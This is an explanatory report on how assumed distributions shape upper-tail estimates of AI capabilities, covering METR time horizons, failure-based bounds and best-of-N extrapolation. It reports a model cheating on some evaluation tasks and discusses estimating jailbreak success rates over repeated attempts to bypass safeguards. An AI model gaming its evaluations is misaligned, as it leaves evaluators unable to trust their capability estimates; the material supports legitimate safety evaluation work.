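# Upper-tail estimates of AI capabilities and how they depend on distributional assumptions

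## What an upper-tail estimate is, and why the assumed distribution matters

An upper-tail estimate of an AI capability is a value that the true or future capability is unlikely to exceed. Forecasters state it as a high percentile, usually the 90th, 95th or 99th. Someone who gives 100 hours as their 95th percentile thinks there is a 5% chance that the real figure is higher. The median is the 50th percentile, so the real figure is equally likely to be above or below it.

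AI developers, outside evaluators and forecasters use upper-tail estimates mostly to judge whether a system might already be dangerous in some respect, or might become so before the next round of testing. They rarely observe the tail directly. An evaluator may have a few dozen attempts at hard tasks, and a forecaster may have two numbers from an expert. To estimate a 99th percentile from these, they assume a distribution family, which is a type of curve with a few parameters, and fit those parameters to the available numbers. Two analysts who fit different families to the same data can report very different upper tails, and the data may not be enough to tell which is right.

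### Why evaluators want a high percentile

A median estimate suits decisions in which guessing too high is about as bad as guessing too low. For dangerous capabilities, guessing too low can be worse, because an evaluator who overrates a model adds unnecessary safeguards, while one who underrates it may allow a harmful capability to be released without any.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) is an example of a developer acting on the upper tail. On August 7 the company said it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the "Critical" level of its safety framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. By September 1 it had run more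 tests, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI attached no percentile to its August judgement, and we cannot tell from one confirmed warning whether the company acts at a 30% chance of danger or a 5% chance.

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, used an explicit percentile when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It projected the capability of OpenAI's models forward to April 2026 and took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, which was 13 hours 25 minutes on the time-horizon scale explained below. METR believed that most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay under 20 hours, a level it still considered too low for catastrophic risk through the threats it was studying. A median projection under 20 hours could have left a large chance that the models would exceed that level.

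The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, requires signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability, capability gains after the assessment, and how accurate similar assessments have been. The chapter sets no number and requires only that the margin be "appropriate for the systemic risk", so a developer using a 90th-percentile estimate and one using a 99th-percentile estimate could both argue that they comply.

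### The time horizon

Many of the numbers in this field are time horizons, a measure that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* for comparing AI systems with people. The evaluator establishes how long each task in a collection takes a skilled person (the task's human time), has the AI system attempt every task, and fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard a task the system can handle, not how long the system works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a two-hour horizon does not cover everything a person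 can do in two hours. The longest of METR's 228 tasks takes a person about 30 hours (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*), so any longer horizon comes from extending the curve.

### Three kinds of percentile

Published time horizons often come with two percentages that measure different things, a success level and a confidence level. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Its 80% time horizon was about 30 minutes, with an interval from 9 to 80 minutes. The 50% and 80% are success levels, meaning how reliably the system must complete the tasks. A higher success level gives a shorter time horizon because only shorter tasks satisfy it. The interval shows METR's uncertainty about the time horizon. A 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side, so its upper end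 is the 97.5th percentile, and a higher confidence level would raise it.

An 80% horizon is therefore cautious for a manager who wants to delegate work, but not for an evaluator who worries about misuse. An attacker whose AI system succeeds one time in ten has an 88% chance of at least one success in twenty independent tries. Real tries are less independent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. Repeated tries help only on the rest, where results were mixed.

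Uncertainty intervals can be very wide. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated on some tasks, and the estimate depended on how METR treated those attempts. Counting them as failures gave 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. The upper end is that high mostly because discarding the attempts left several informative long tasks with no results. METR did not regard any of the GPT-5.6 Sol estimates as robust.

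A percentile can also describe a population whose members differ, such as the queries that users send to a chatbot. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a model's answer shows a particular harmful behaviour. The most dangerous query in 100,000 is near the 99.999th percentile of that population. Perfect knowledge of the model would shrink METR's interval to a point but would not change this percentile.

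Population percentiles matter because models can receive a very large number of queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives the chance that the worst of n queries exceeds a risk threshold as 1 − pⁿ, where p is the probability that a single query stays at or below the threshold. If one query in 100,000 exceeds the threshold, 100,000 independent queries have a 63% chance of including at least one that does, and a million queries almost certainly include one.

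The best result from many attempts is also a population figure. METR built a "composite" agent that matches, on each task, the best agent METR had tested on it. Its 50% horizon was about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max alone. METR called the figure significantly biased upward because the method picks the luckiest agent for each task after the results are in.

An upper-tail estimate is a percentile of uncertainty, but the uncertain quantity may itself refer to a success level or to the worst member of a population. For example, METR's figure of 13 hours 25 minutes is the 97.5th percentile of its uncertainty about a 50% time horizon. A reader needs both the 97.5th percentile and the 50% success level to understand what METR was claiming.

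### Distribution families and tail weight

Task lengths cannot be negative and can range from seconds to weeks, so analysts tend to describe them with families of distributions that cover only positive numbers and have a long right tail. Three such families are common.

- **Lognormal:** the logarithm of the quantity follows the normal bell curve. Quantities that arise from multiplying many independent factors tend towards this shape.
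- **Weibull:** engineers use this family mainly for the time until a component fails. A shape parameter controls how quickly the tail falls away.
- **Log-logistic:** the odds that the quantity lies below a given value grow as a fixed power of that value. METR's fitted success curve has this form.

The families differ most at the far end, where probability falls quickly as values grow if the tail is thin and slowly if it is heavy. Statisticians usually call a tail heavy if it eventually falls more slowly than any exponential curve. By this definition, lognormal and log-logistic tails are always heavy, but a Weibull tail is heavy only when its shape parameter is below 1.

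Heavy-tailed distributions still differ greatly from one another. Far out on a log-logistic curve, each doubling of the value divides the chance of exceeding it by roughly the same factor. On a lognormal or Weibull curve, that factor grows with every doubling, eventually much faster on the Weibull curve.

### One forecast and three curves

Suppose a forecaster gives a median of 20 hours and a 90th percentile of 100 hours for a model's time horizon. Each of the three families has two parameters, so exactly one curve from each passes through both points.

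The lognormal fit is centred at ln 20 = 2.9957 on the logarithmic scale. The 90th percentile lies ln 100 − ln 20 = 1.6094 above the centre, which is 1.2816 standard deviations in a normal distribution, so one standard deviation is 1.6094 / 1.2816 = 1.2558. The 99th percentile lies 2.3263 standard deviations above the centre, at exp(2.9957 + 2.3263 × 1.2558), or about 371 hours. Matching the same two percentiles with the Weibull and log-logistic formulas gives a Weibull curve with shape 0.746 and scale 32.7 hours, and a log-logistic curve with shape 1.365 and scale 20 hours.

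| Percentile | Weibull (hours) | Lognormal (hours) | Log-logistic (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 90th | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 95th | 142 | 158 | 173 |
| 99th | 253 | 371 | 579 |
| 99.9th | 436 | 969 | 3,149 |

The highest and lowest estimates differ by 22% at the 95th percentile, by a factor of 2.3 at the 99th and by a factor of 7 at the 99.9th. These differences come entirely from the assumed distribution, since the forecaster's two numbers are the same in each case. The table doesn't show the full range of possible tails, because even the thinnest of the three, the Weibull, has a shape parameter below 1 and is therefore formally heavy-tailed.

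The curves differ more in the probability of exceeding a fixed danger threshold. If an evaluator considered a 500-hour horizon dangerous, the chance of exceeding it would be about 1 in 2,100 under the Weibull curve, 1 in 190 under the lognormal and 1 in 82 under the log-logistic. Raising the threshold to 1,000 hours would cut the Weibull chance by a factor of nearly 180, the lognormal chance by a factor of 5.6 and the log-logistic chance by a factor of 2.6.

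A 95th percentile estimate depends mostly on the quality of the forecaster's stated numbers, while a 99.9th percentile estimate depends mostly on the assumed distribution family. If the forecaster had said 120 hours instead of 100 for the 90th percentile, the lognormal 95th percentile would have risen from 158 to 199 hours, a bigger change than switching families produces in that row of the table. The same revision would have raised the lognormal 99.9th percentile from 969 to about 1,500 hours, which is well inside the range that the three families span.

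More data between the median and the 90th percentile would do little to settle the choice of curve, because the three curves never differ by more than four percentage points in that range. At 40 hours, where they are about as far apart as they get there, the Weibull curve has 69% of its probability below that value, the lognormal 71% and the log-logistic 72%. An analyst who could only count the share of cases below 40 hours would need roughly 7,000 independent cases before the gap between the lognormal and log-logistic curves reached two standard errors. Yet the 99.9th percentiles of those two curves differ by a factor of more than three.

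The curves differ somewhat more at the low end, with 34%, 29% and 28% of their probability below 10 hours. An analyst could use that difference to help choose a distribution family, but the choice would apply to the upper tail only if the same formula describes both ends, which is itself an assumption.

Human height follows a normal curve only up to two or three standard deviations from the mean, according to *Forecasting extreme outcomes*, an introduction to the statistics of maxima. A forecaster who assumes the curve holds further out will underestimate how extreme the tallest and shortest people are, even though it fits nearly everyone very well.

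Jones and colleagues found a similar failure in language models. They tried to predict the highest elicitation probability among tens of thousands of queries from samples of 100 to 1,000. One method fitted a lognormal curve to the negative logarithms of all the sampled probabilities, so the ordinary queries largely determined the forecast. The other used only the ten highest scores and a formula from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. The lognormal method underestimated the true maximum 72% of the time, and the tail-only method did so 34% of the time. An unbiased method would underestimate it half the time, so the lognormal forecasts tended to be too low and the tail-only forecasts too high. The researchers consider underestimates the more serious error because they give developers a false sense of security.

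## Bounds from a handful of attempts

An evaluator may give an AI system ten attempts at a dangerous task and see it fail every time. The evaluator can't fit a curve to ten failures, but can use them to bound the system's success rate from above. The bound depends on what the evaluator assumes about the attempts, and it weakens quickly when applied to many further attempts instead of one.

### Ten failures in ten attempts

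Suppose the attempts are independent and each succeeds with the same probability p. Ten failures then have probability (1 − p)¹⁰. At p = 50% they would happen in about one test in a thousand, so an evaluator who sees them can reject a rate that high. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which ten failures would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.259

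The evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is no higher than about 26%. The 95% refers to the method, which sets the bound below the true rate in at most 5% of tests. In 1934, Clopper and Pearson published the general version, which also covers records with some successes.

When all n attempts fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The exact bound satisfies n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, where ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p. The rule gives 30% for ten attempts, which is a little high, and 3% for a hundred, where the exact bound is 2.95%. Ruling out small rates takes many attempts, since a bound of 1% requires 299 failures in a row and a bound of 0.1% requires 2,995.

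The confidence level matters less than the number of attempts. Ten failures give a bound of 21% at 90% confidence and 37% at 99%.

### How much the prior contributes

A Bayesian analyst starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what they believed about the success rate before the test, and updates it with the results. The prior for a success rate is usually a beta distribution. Beta(α, β) has a density proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1) and a mean of α/(α + β). After k successes in n attempts, the updated distribution is Beta(α + k, β + n − k).

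A uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Ten failures turn it into Beta(1, 11), whose 95th percentile is 1 − 0.05^(1/11), or 23.8%. That is also the exact bound for eleven failures, so a uniform prior has the same effect here as one more failed attempt. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), another common default, puts more probability near 0 and near 100%, and its 95th percentile after ten failures is 17.1%.

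Both priors are meant to express ignorance. An analyst who believes that a system can do a task either fairly reliably or hardly at all might instead choose Beta(0.05, 0.95). This prior has a mean of 5% but puts about 70% of its probability below 1 in 1,000. The table gives the 95% upper limit under each method for a system that failed all ten attempts and for one that succeeded in five of ten.

| Method | No successes in 10 | 5 successes in 10 |
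|---|---|---|
| Exact bound | 25.9% | 77.8% |
| Uniform prior | 23.8% | 72.9% |
| Jeffreys prior | 17.1% | 73.8% |
| Beta(0.05, 0.95) prior | 2.5% | 70% |

The four limits lie within eight percentage points of each other when there are five successes, but the highest is ten times the lowest when there are none. Ten attempts all fail 90% of the time if the true success rate is 1%, and 99.9% of the time if it is 0.01%. Ten failures therefore hardly distinguish these two rates, and the probability assigned to each depends mostly on the prior. An evaluator who reports a Bayesian limit when there are no successes should state the prior and give the exact bound next to the limit.

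### From one attempt to many

Suppose a system succeeds on 5% of attempts, averaged over a set of tasks. If every task has the same 5% rate and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts at a task is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. If the rates instead vary across tasks, following a Beta(0.05, 0.95) distribution, the average is still 5% but the chance falls to about 20%.

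The second figure comes from the beta-binomial formula. On a task with success rate θ, the chance of N failures is (1 − θ)ᴺ. Averaging this over the beta distribution means multiplying it by the density and integrating over θ from 0 to 1:

P(no success in N) = ∫ (1 − θ)ᴺ θ^(α−1) (1 − θ)^(β−1) dθ / B(α, β) = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

Here B is the beta function, the constant that makes the density integrate to one. The ratio can be written as a product of N factors:

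β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1)

For Beta(0.05, 0.95), the first attempt fails with probability 0.95. If it fails, the second fails with probability 1.95/2 = 0.975, and if that fails too, the third fails with probability 2.95/3 = 0.983. These factors rise towards 1 because each failure makes it more likely that the task is one the system cannot do. After 49 failures, the next attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The first fifty factors multiply to 0.797, which leaves a 20% chance of at least one success. If every task had the same 5% success rate, every factor would be 0.95.

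The correlation between two attempts at the same task is 1/(α + β + 1), which is 50% in this example. A Beta(0.5, 9.5) distribution also has a mean of 5%, but its correlation is only 9%, and it gives a 60% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts.

If an evaluator knows only that a system succeeds on 5% of attempts on average, its chance of solving a randomly chosen task at least once in 50 attempts could be anywhere from 5% to 92%. The chance is 5% if the system always succeeds on one task in twenty and never on the others, and 92% if all tasks are equally hard and attempts are independent. Assuming independent attempts with a common success rate therefore gives the highest estimate, which makes it the cautious choice for someone worried about misuse, provided the 5% average is right.

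The formula also applies when the beta distribution describes an analyst's uncertainty about a single task. After ten failures, the chance of at least one success in the next 50 attempts is 82% under the uniform prior, 59% under the Jeffreys prior and 8% under the Beta(0.05, 0.95) prior. The exact bound doesn't narrow this range, because a system with a 26% success rate would almost certainly succeed at least once in 50 attempts. Ten failures provide very little evidence about a much longer series.

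Real test results look more like the correlated case. Nguyen and Fithian examined the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, where each set contains one AI system's runs at one task. If all runs were independent and a fitted success curve gave the right probability for each task, about 60% of the sets should have been all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. This is partly because tasks that take humans the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI system, which a curve based on human time alone ignores. Nguyen and Fithian's preferred model therefore has a beta-binomial term for correlated runs, which gives less weight to tasks with many repeats.

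Correlation also makes repeated runs less informative about a system's average success rate. If runs at the same task have a correlation of 0.5, ten of them provide about as much information about the average as 1.8 runs at separate tasks. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that evaluators often overlook how attempts are nested within tasks and tasks within domains, and so may over- or underestimate capabilities. It recommends hierarchical Bayesian models, which estimate the variation at each level separately.

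### Predicting success at many attempts from few

Running 10,000 attempts at every task is expensive, so several groups have tried to predict success at large numbers of attempts from small samples. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed why such predictions depend on the hardest tasks. They used results from language models on 128 mathematics problems and from attempts to get past AI systems' safeguards with 159 harmful prompts. For each problem or prompt, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially as attempts increased, as it would if attempts were independent. The average of these chances across problems or prompts usually fell much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts.

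Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average failure rate follows a power law in the number of attempts only if the distribution of single-attempt success rates also follows a power law near zero. Beta distributions do. For Beta(α, β), the share of tasks still unsolved after N attempts falls roughly as N^(−α), so with α = 0.05, ten times as many attempts reduce the unsolved share by only 11%. One model in the data, Llama 3 8B, had no very resistant prompts. Every prompt succeeded within the attempts allowed, and the unsolved share fell faster than any power law.

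An upper-tail estimate for many attempts therefore depends on the lower tail of the success rates, which is hardest to measure with small samples. A hundred attempts will usually all fail whether the true rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), whose group overlaps with the first, found in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that the choice of fitting method made a large difference. The most common method, which plots the success rate against the number of attempts on logarithmic scales and extends a straight line, often predicted success rates above 100%. The points on such a plot all come from the same runs, so their errors are correlated, which ordinary regression ignores. The method that Schaeffer and colleagues had used sorted tasks into bins by their observed success rate, and it consistently predicted too little success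 at large numbers of attempts.

Kazdan and colleagues instead fitted the beta-binomial formula directly to the counts of successes and attempts. They made new attempts on the tasks with the fewest successes so far, which fits their calculation that the most informative tasks for predicting success within k attempts have a success rate near 1/(2k), or 1 in 2,000 for k = 1,000. They checked the predictions against 10,000 recorded attempts at each of 100 to 200 tasks in coding, mathematics and harmful requests. Their method came closest to the recorded results across the models and datasets they tested. The allocation clearly helped on simulated data with a few very hard tasks, but they could not easily show how much of the gain on real data came from it alone.

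Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, also fitted a beta distribution, but they anchored the forecast to the success rate that they had already measured at n attempts. If α is the fitted parameter, their estimate for N attempts is

1 − (1 − success rate at n) × (n/N)^α

They used 100 attempts per prompt to predict the success rate within 1,000 attempts. They report an average error of 1.66 percentage points in the abstract and 1.25 in the introduction, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. They also found that the ranking of methods can change with the number of attempts. One method of bypassing GPT-4.1-mini's safeguards did worse than another on a single attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth.

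These results support extrapolation by a factor of ten and, with less precision, somewhat beyond, but not much further. Kazdan and colleagues could not measure success rates below 1 in 10,000, and they note that AI companies need predictions for numbers of attempts several orders of magnitude larger than theirs. The methods also assume that the success rate on each task stays fixed, so they do not cover an attacker who learns from failures.

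The beta family also assumes that every task will eventually be solved. In the Beta(0.05, 0.95) example, the share of tasks solved at least once rises from 23% after 100 attempts to 39% after 10,000. If the tasks still unsolved after 100 attempts were impossible, the share would stay at 23%. An evaluator who stopped at 100 attempts per task would see the same results in both cases.

### Milestones and expert help

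In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether AI agents could do tasks such as acquiring resources or setting up their own infrastructure. Complete successes were rare, so the researchers proposed two ways to estimate success rates too low to observe.

Their milestone method splits a task into steps that the agent must complete in order. The evaluator starts the agent several times at each step, with the earlier steps already done, and multiplies the success rates. On a task called "Implement paper", Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra models failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. With uniform priors on the four rates, the researchers reported a 97.5% upper limit below 1 in 2,700 on the chance that one attempt completes the whole task. Forty failures at the whole task would have given an exact limit of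 8.8%, or about 1 in 11.

The expert best-of-N method is for tasks that an agent cannot finish even with milestones. At each step, the evaluator samples N possible actions and ranks them by the probability the model assigns them, and a human expert picks the first one that makes progress. If that action is ranked i-th, the evaluator multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)). This factor can never exceed one half, even at a step where almost any action would make progress, so a 20-step task in which the expert always accepts the first suggestion would get an estimate of about 1 in a million.

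Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested both methods on ten multi-step tasks, mostly with GPT-4o. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and compared the observed success rate with the estimates. When they counted a run as successful only if the agent had passed every milestone in order, the true rate fell outside the milestone method's 97.5% interval on just one task. When they judged only the final answer, the true rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the method consistently underestimated it because agents had found solutions that did not pass through the chosen milestones. The best-of-N estimates were too low throughout and had little relation to the true rates.

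A benchmark of 100 complete runs can only check success rates of a few percent or more, so the experiment did not measure the error at the very low rates for which Phuong and colleagues designed the methods. The cause that Højmark and colleagues identified would still apply at those rates. They expect longer and more complex tasks to have more possible routes to a solution, which would make the underestimate worse.

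Evaluators still use milestones, mostly to measure progress. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends them because they can show gradual improvement that a pass-or-fail test would miss. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) returned to the statistical question of what a record of failures at every milestone implies for an agent that keeps trying.

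An agent's chance of finishing a task with k milestones in B attempts depends on what it loses when it fails. An attempt here is one try at one milestone, and each succeeds with probability p. If the agent must start again from the beginning after a failure, it needs k successes in a row, and its chance of finishing is about B × pᵏ when p is small. If it keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs only k successes in total, and the chance is about (Bp)ᵏ/k!.

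Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this to the "Implement paper" record of ten failures at each of four milestones. They asked how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the answer is at least 169 attempts by a formula and 185 by a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps its progress, the answer is 10. The record is compatible with a success rate of 8.8% at every milestone. At that rate, an agent's chance of finishing within 50 attempts is about 65% if it keeps its progress and less than 0.3% if it always starts again.

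The calculation also implies a limit for one complete run of about 1 in 16,600, roughly a sixth of the 1 in 2,700 that Phuong and colleagues reported from the same failures. Their figure is a percentile of the analysts' beliefs, starting from a uniform prior, while the lower figure is a guarantee about the exact method. The gap still shows that a uniform prior can give a higher limit than the exact method as well as a lower one.

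All the milestone figures assume that an agent is no more likely to pass a milestone after reaching it on its own than after starting there from a prepared state. This assumption fails when the milestones share a cause of success. Suppose a two-step task succeeds only when a certain tool works, which happens in 5% of runs, and the agent then completes both steps. An evaluator who tests the steps separately finds a 5% rate for each and multiplies them to get 0.25%, but the true rate is 5%. In general, the chance of passing all four milestones cannot exceed the lowest of the four rates, and ten failures at each milestone limit that rate only to 8.8%. Without the assumption, the milestone method gives no tighter a bound than forty failures at the whole task.

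Correlation therefore lowers the chance that at least one of many repeated attempts succeeds, but raises the chance that an agent passes a whole series of steps. An evaluator who assumes independence will tend to overestimate the risk in the first case and underestimate it in the second.

### Bounds without a distribution family

Some tests produce measured values instead of passes and failures, such as a risk score for each of many queries. If the values are independent draws from one population, an evaluator can bound a high percentile of that population without assuming a distribution family. Each value has a 95% chance of lying below the 95th percentile, so all N values lie below it with probability 0.95ᴺ. For N = 59 this is just under 5%, so the largest of 59 values exceeds the 95th percentile with 95% confidence. Bounding the 99th percentile takes 299 values, which is also the number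 of consecutive failures needed to bound a success rate at 1%, because the calculation is the same.

*Exact Risk-Complexity Laws for Projective Boundaries in Scenario Optimization and Distribution-Free Certification* (2026) gives the general formula for a bound determined by k of the N data points. The chance that more than a share ε of the population lies beyond the bound is the sum, for i from 0 to k − 1, of C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i), where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. With k = 1 this is (1 − ε)ᴺ, the rule above. With k = 2 the evaluator uses the second-largest value, which protects against one faulty measurement but raises the number of values needed to bound the 95th percentile from 59 to 93.

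With few values, the method can bound only lower percentiles. The largest of ten values is a 95%-confidence bound only for the 74th percentile. The values must also be independent, and those from related tasks are not, which matters because METR's 228 tasks belong to only 79 families. Even with the 59 values needed to bound the 95th percentile, the bound can be far too high, because the largest value has a 45% chance of lying above the 99th percentile. On the previous section's lognormal curve, the 95th percentile is 158 hours and the 99th is 371 hours, so an evaluator would have a 45% chance of reporting more than 371 hours.

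Cantelli's inequality bounds the upper tail using only the mean μ and standard deviation σ, so it does not require a sample of extreme values. For any distribution with these two values, the probability that a result X is at least t standard deviations above the mean is at most 1/(1 + t²). The proof applies Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity can be much larger than its average, to (X − μ + c)² and chooses the constant c that gives the lowest bound.

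Setting 1/(1 + t²) to 5% gives t = √19, so the 95th percentile is at most 4.36 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.645 for a normal distribution. For the 99th percentile, the limit is 9.95 and the normal value is 2.33. The limit can't be tightened without more information about the distribution, because a distribution with 5% of its probability 4.36 standard deviations above the mean and the rest 0.23 below reaches it exactly.

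The inequality assumes that the standard deviation is finite and that the analyst knows it. When the tail is heavy, ten observations give a poor estimate of the standard deviation, because they usually miss the rare large values that contribute most to it. The log-logistic curve of the previous section, fitted to a median of 20 hours and a 90th percentile of 100, has no finite standard deviation, so the inequality does not apply to the hours themselves, but an analyst can apply it to their logarithm. With the lognormal fit's mean and standard deviation on the log scale, the inequality puts the 95th percentile at most at about 4,770 hours, thirty times the 158 hours that the lognormal curve gives.

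## How the assumed success curve sets the measured time horizon

METR estimates a time horizon from a fitted curve, so the estimate depends on the kind of curve as well as the test results. For most of the AI models METR has tested, using a different curve changes the 50% horizon only a little. The change is largest for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon on METR's chart in March 2026. METR's usual curve gives it a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, while another reasonable curve fitted to the same results gives about 8 hours 20 minutes.

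### METR's calculation step by step

Each of METR's 79 task families contains between one and about twenty similar tasks. METR usually pays several skilled people to try each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's human time. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because people's times on a task are roughly lognormal, and they found that it predicted AI success better than the ordinary average. METR has no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate for those.

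The AI model then attempts each task, usually eight times, and METR records each attempt as a success or a failure. On tasks with a continuous score, METR counts an attempt as a success if it reaches a threshold based on human performance. When Kwa and colleagues instead used the continuous scores directly, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was nearly two hours, about twice the pass-or-fail figure. They thought this was an overestimate, because on most tasks an average score of 0.5 is easier to reach than human-level performance in half of the attempts.

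METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with the logarithm of human time on the horizontal axis. If t is a task's human time, the chance of success is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The odds of success are therefore (h/t)^β. At t = h they are even, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. With β = 1, doubling the human time halves the odds.

METR chooses the h and β that make the recorded successes and failures most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. It weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 has four times the influence of a single-task family instead of sixteen times. METR fits each AI model separately, so one model's results do not affect another's horizon. It estimates the uncertainty with a bootstrap over families, tasks and attempts.

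Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any success level p:

t(p) = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope of the success curve. It is a quarter of h if β = 1 and about a tenth of h if β = 0.6. Under METR's curve, Claude Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of roughly 70 minutes, about a tenth of its 50% horizon, so its slope is about 0.6.

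The same formula gives horizons at the low success rates that matter for misuse. Because the logistic curve is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, the ratio of the 20% horizon to the 50% horizon equals the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon. For Opus 4.6, this gives a 20% horizon of about 120 hours, four times the human time for the longest task in the suite. A Weibull curve through the same 50% and 80% horizons would give about 70 hours, and METR has no tasks in that range to test which curve fits better.

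### How failures on easy tasks lengthen the 50% horizon

Alexander Barry's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) examines how much the published horizons depend on modelling choices. Much of the dependence comes from the shortest tasks. Under a steep logistic curve, a strong AI model is almost certain to succeed at a task that takes a person a minute, but AI models do sometimes fail such tasks.

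Maximum likelihood heavily penalizes a curve that predicts near-certain success on easy tasks the model sometimes fails. Suppose a model succeeds in nine of ten attempts at such tasks. That record is 39 times more probable if the true success rate is 90% than if it is 99.9%. A few failures on easy tasks can therefore outweigh many results on harder tasks and make the fitted curve shallower.

To measure the effect, Barry replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes and refitted the curve. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

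The reported horizons imply that the two fitted curves cross at between five and six hours of human time, where both give a success rate of about 60%. The shallower curve, fitted to the real results, is lower on shorter tasks and higher on longer ones, so it gives a shorter 80% horizon and a longer 50% horizon. At 30 hours, the time the longest task takes a human, the shallower curve gives a 37% chance of success and the steeper one about 24%.

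The suite lacks longer tasks that could constrain the right-hand end of the curve. Opus 4.6 was the only model whose 50% horizon fell substantially in this test. Barry thinks this is because its horizon is closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

### The regularization mistake

Until March 3, 2026, METR's fitting procedure also accidentally made every curve slightly flatter than the data alone would have. It maximized the weighted log-likelihood multiplied by 10, minus β². The β² term was a regularization penalty that favored smaller values of β, which give flatter curves.

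The flattening raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models, tended to lower those of the weakest, and had little effect on those in between. It generally lowered 80% horizons. METR corrected it by raising the multiplier from 10 to 100,000, which leaves the penalty in the code but makes it negligible. The correction reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

Kwa and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty in their original sensitivity analysis and found that it made little difference to the growth trend. But the strongest model they tested, OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of 110 minutes, well inside the range of task lengths, so the analysis could not have revealed a bias that matters only when a model's horizon is near the length of the longest tasks.

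### Other curves for the same results

Barry fitted a range of other curves to see how much the horizons would change. Several allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. One, which he called a reliability ceiling, multiplies the logistic curve by 0.995, so even the easiest task has a failure rate of at least one in 200. He based the figure loosely on research into how often people fail at trivial tasks. He also combined the ceiling with a beta-binomial term that gives repeated attempts at a task a correlation of 0.1.

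The Cauchy curve is 1/2 + arctan(x)/π, where x = β × ln(h/t), the same quantity that the logistic curve uses. The two curves nearly agree at success levels between 50% and 80%, but where the logistic curve gives a 0.1% chance of failure, the Cauchy curve gives 4.6%. An unexpected failure on an easy task therefore changes the Cauchy fit much less than the logistic fit.

Another approach keeps the logistic curve but fits it by least squares, which minimizes the squared difference between observed and fitted success rates. Under maximum likelihood, a failure at a task with a fitted success rate of 99.9% adds ten times as much to the loss as a failure at a task with a fitted rate of 50%, compared with four times as much under least squares.

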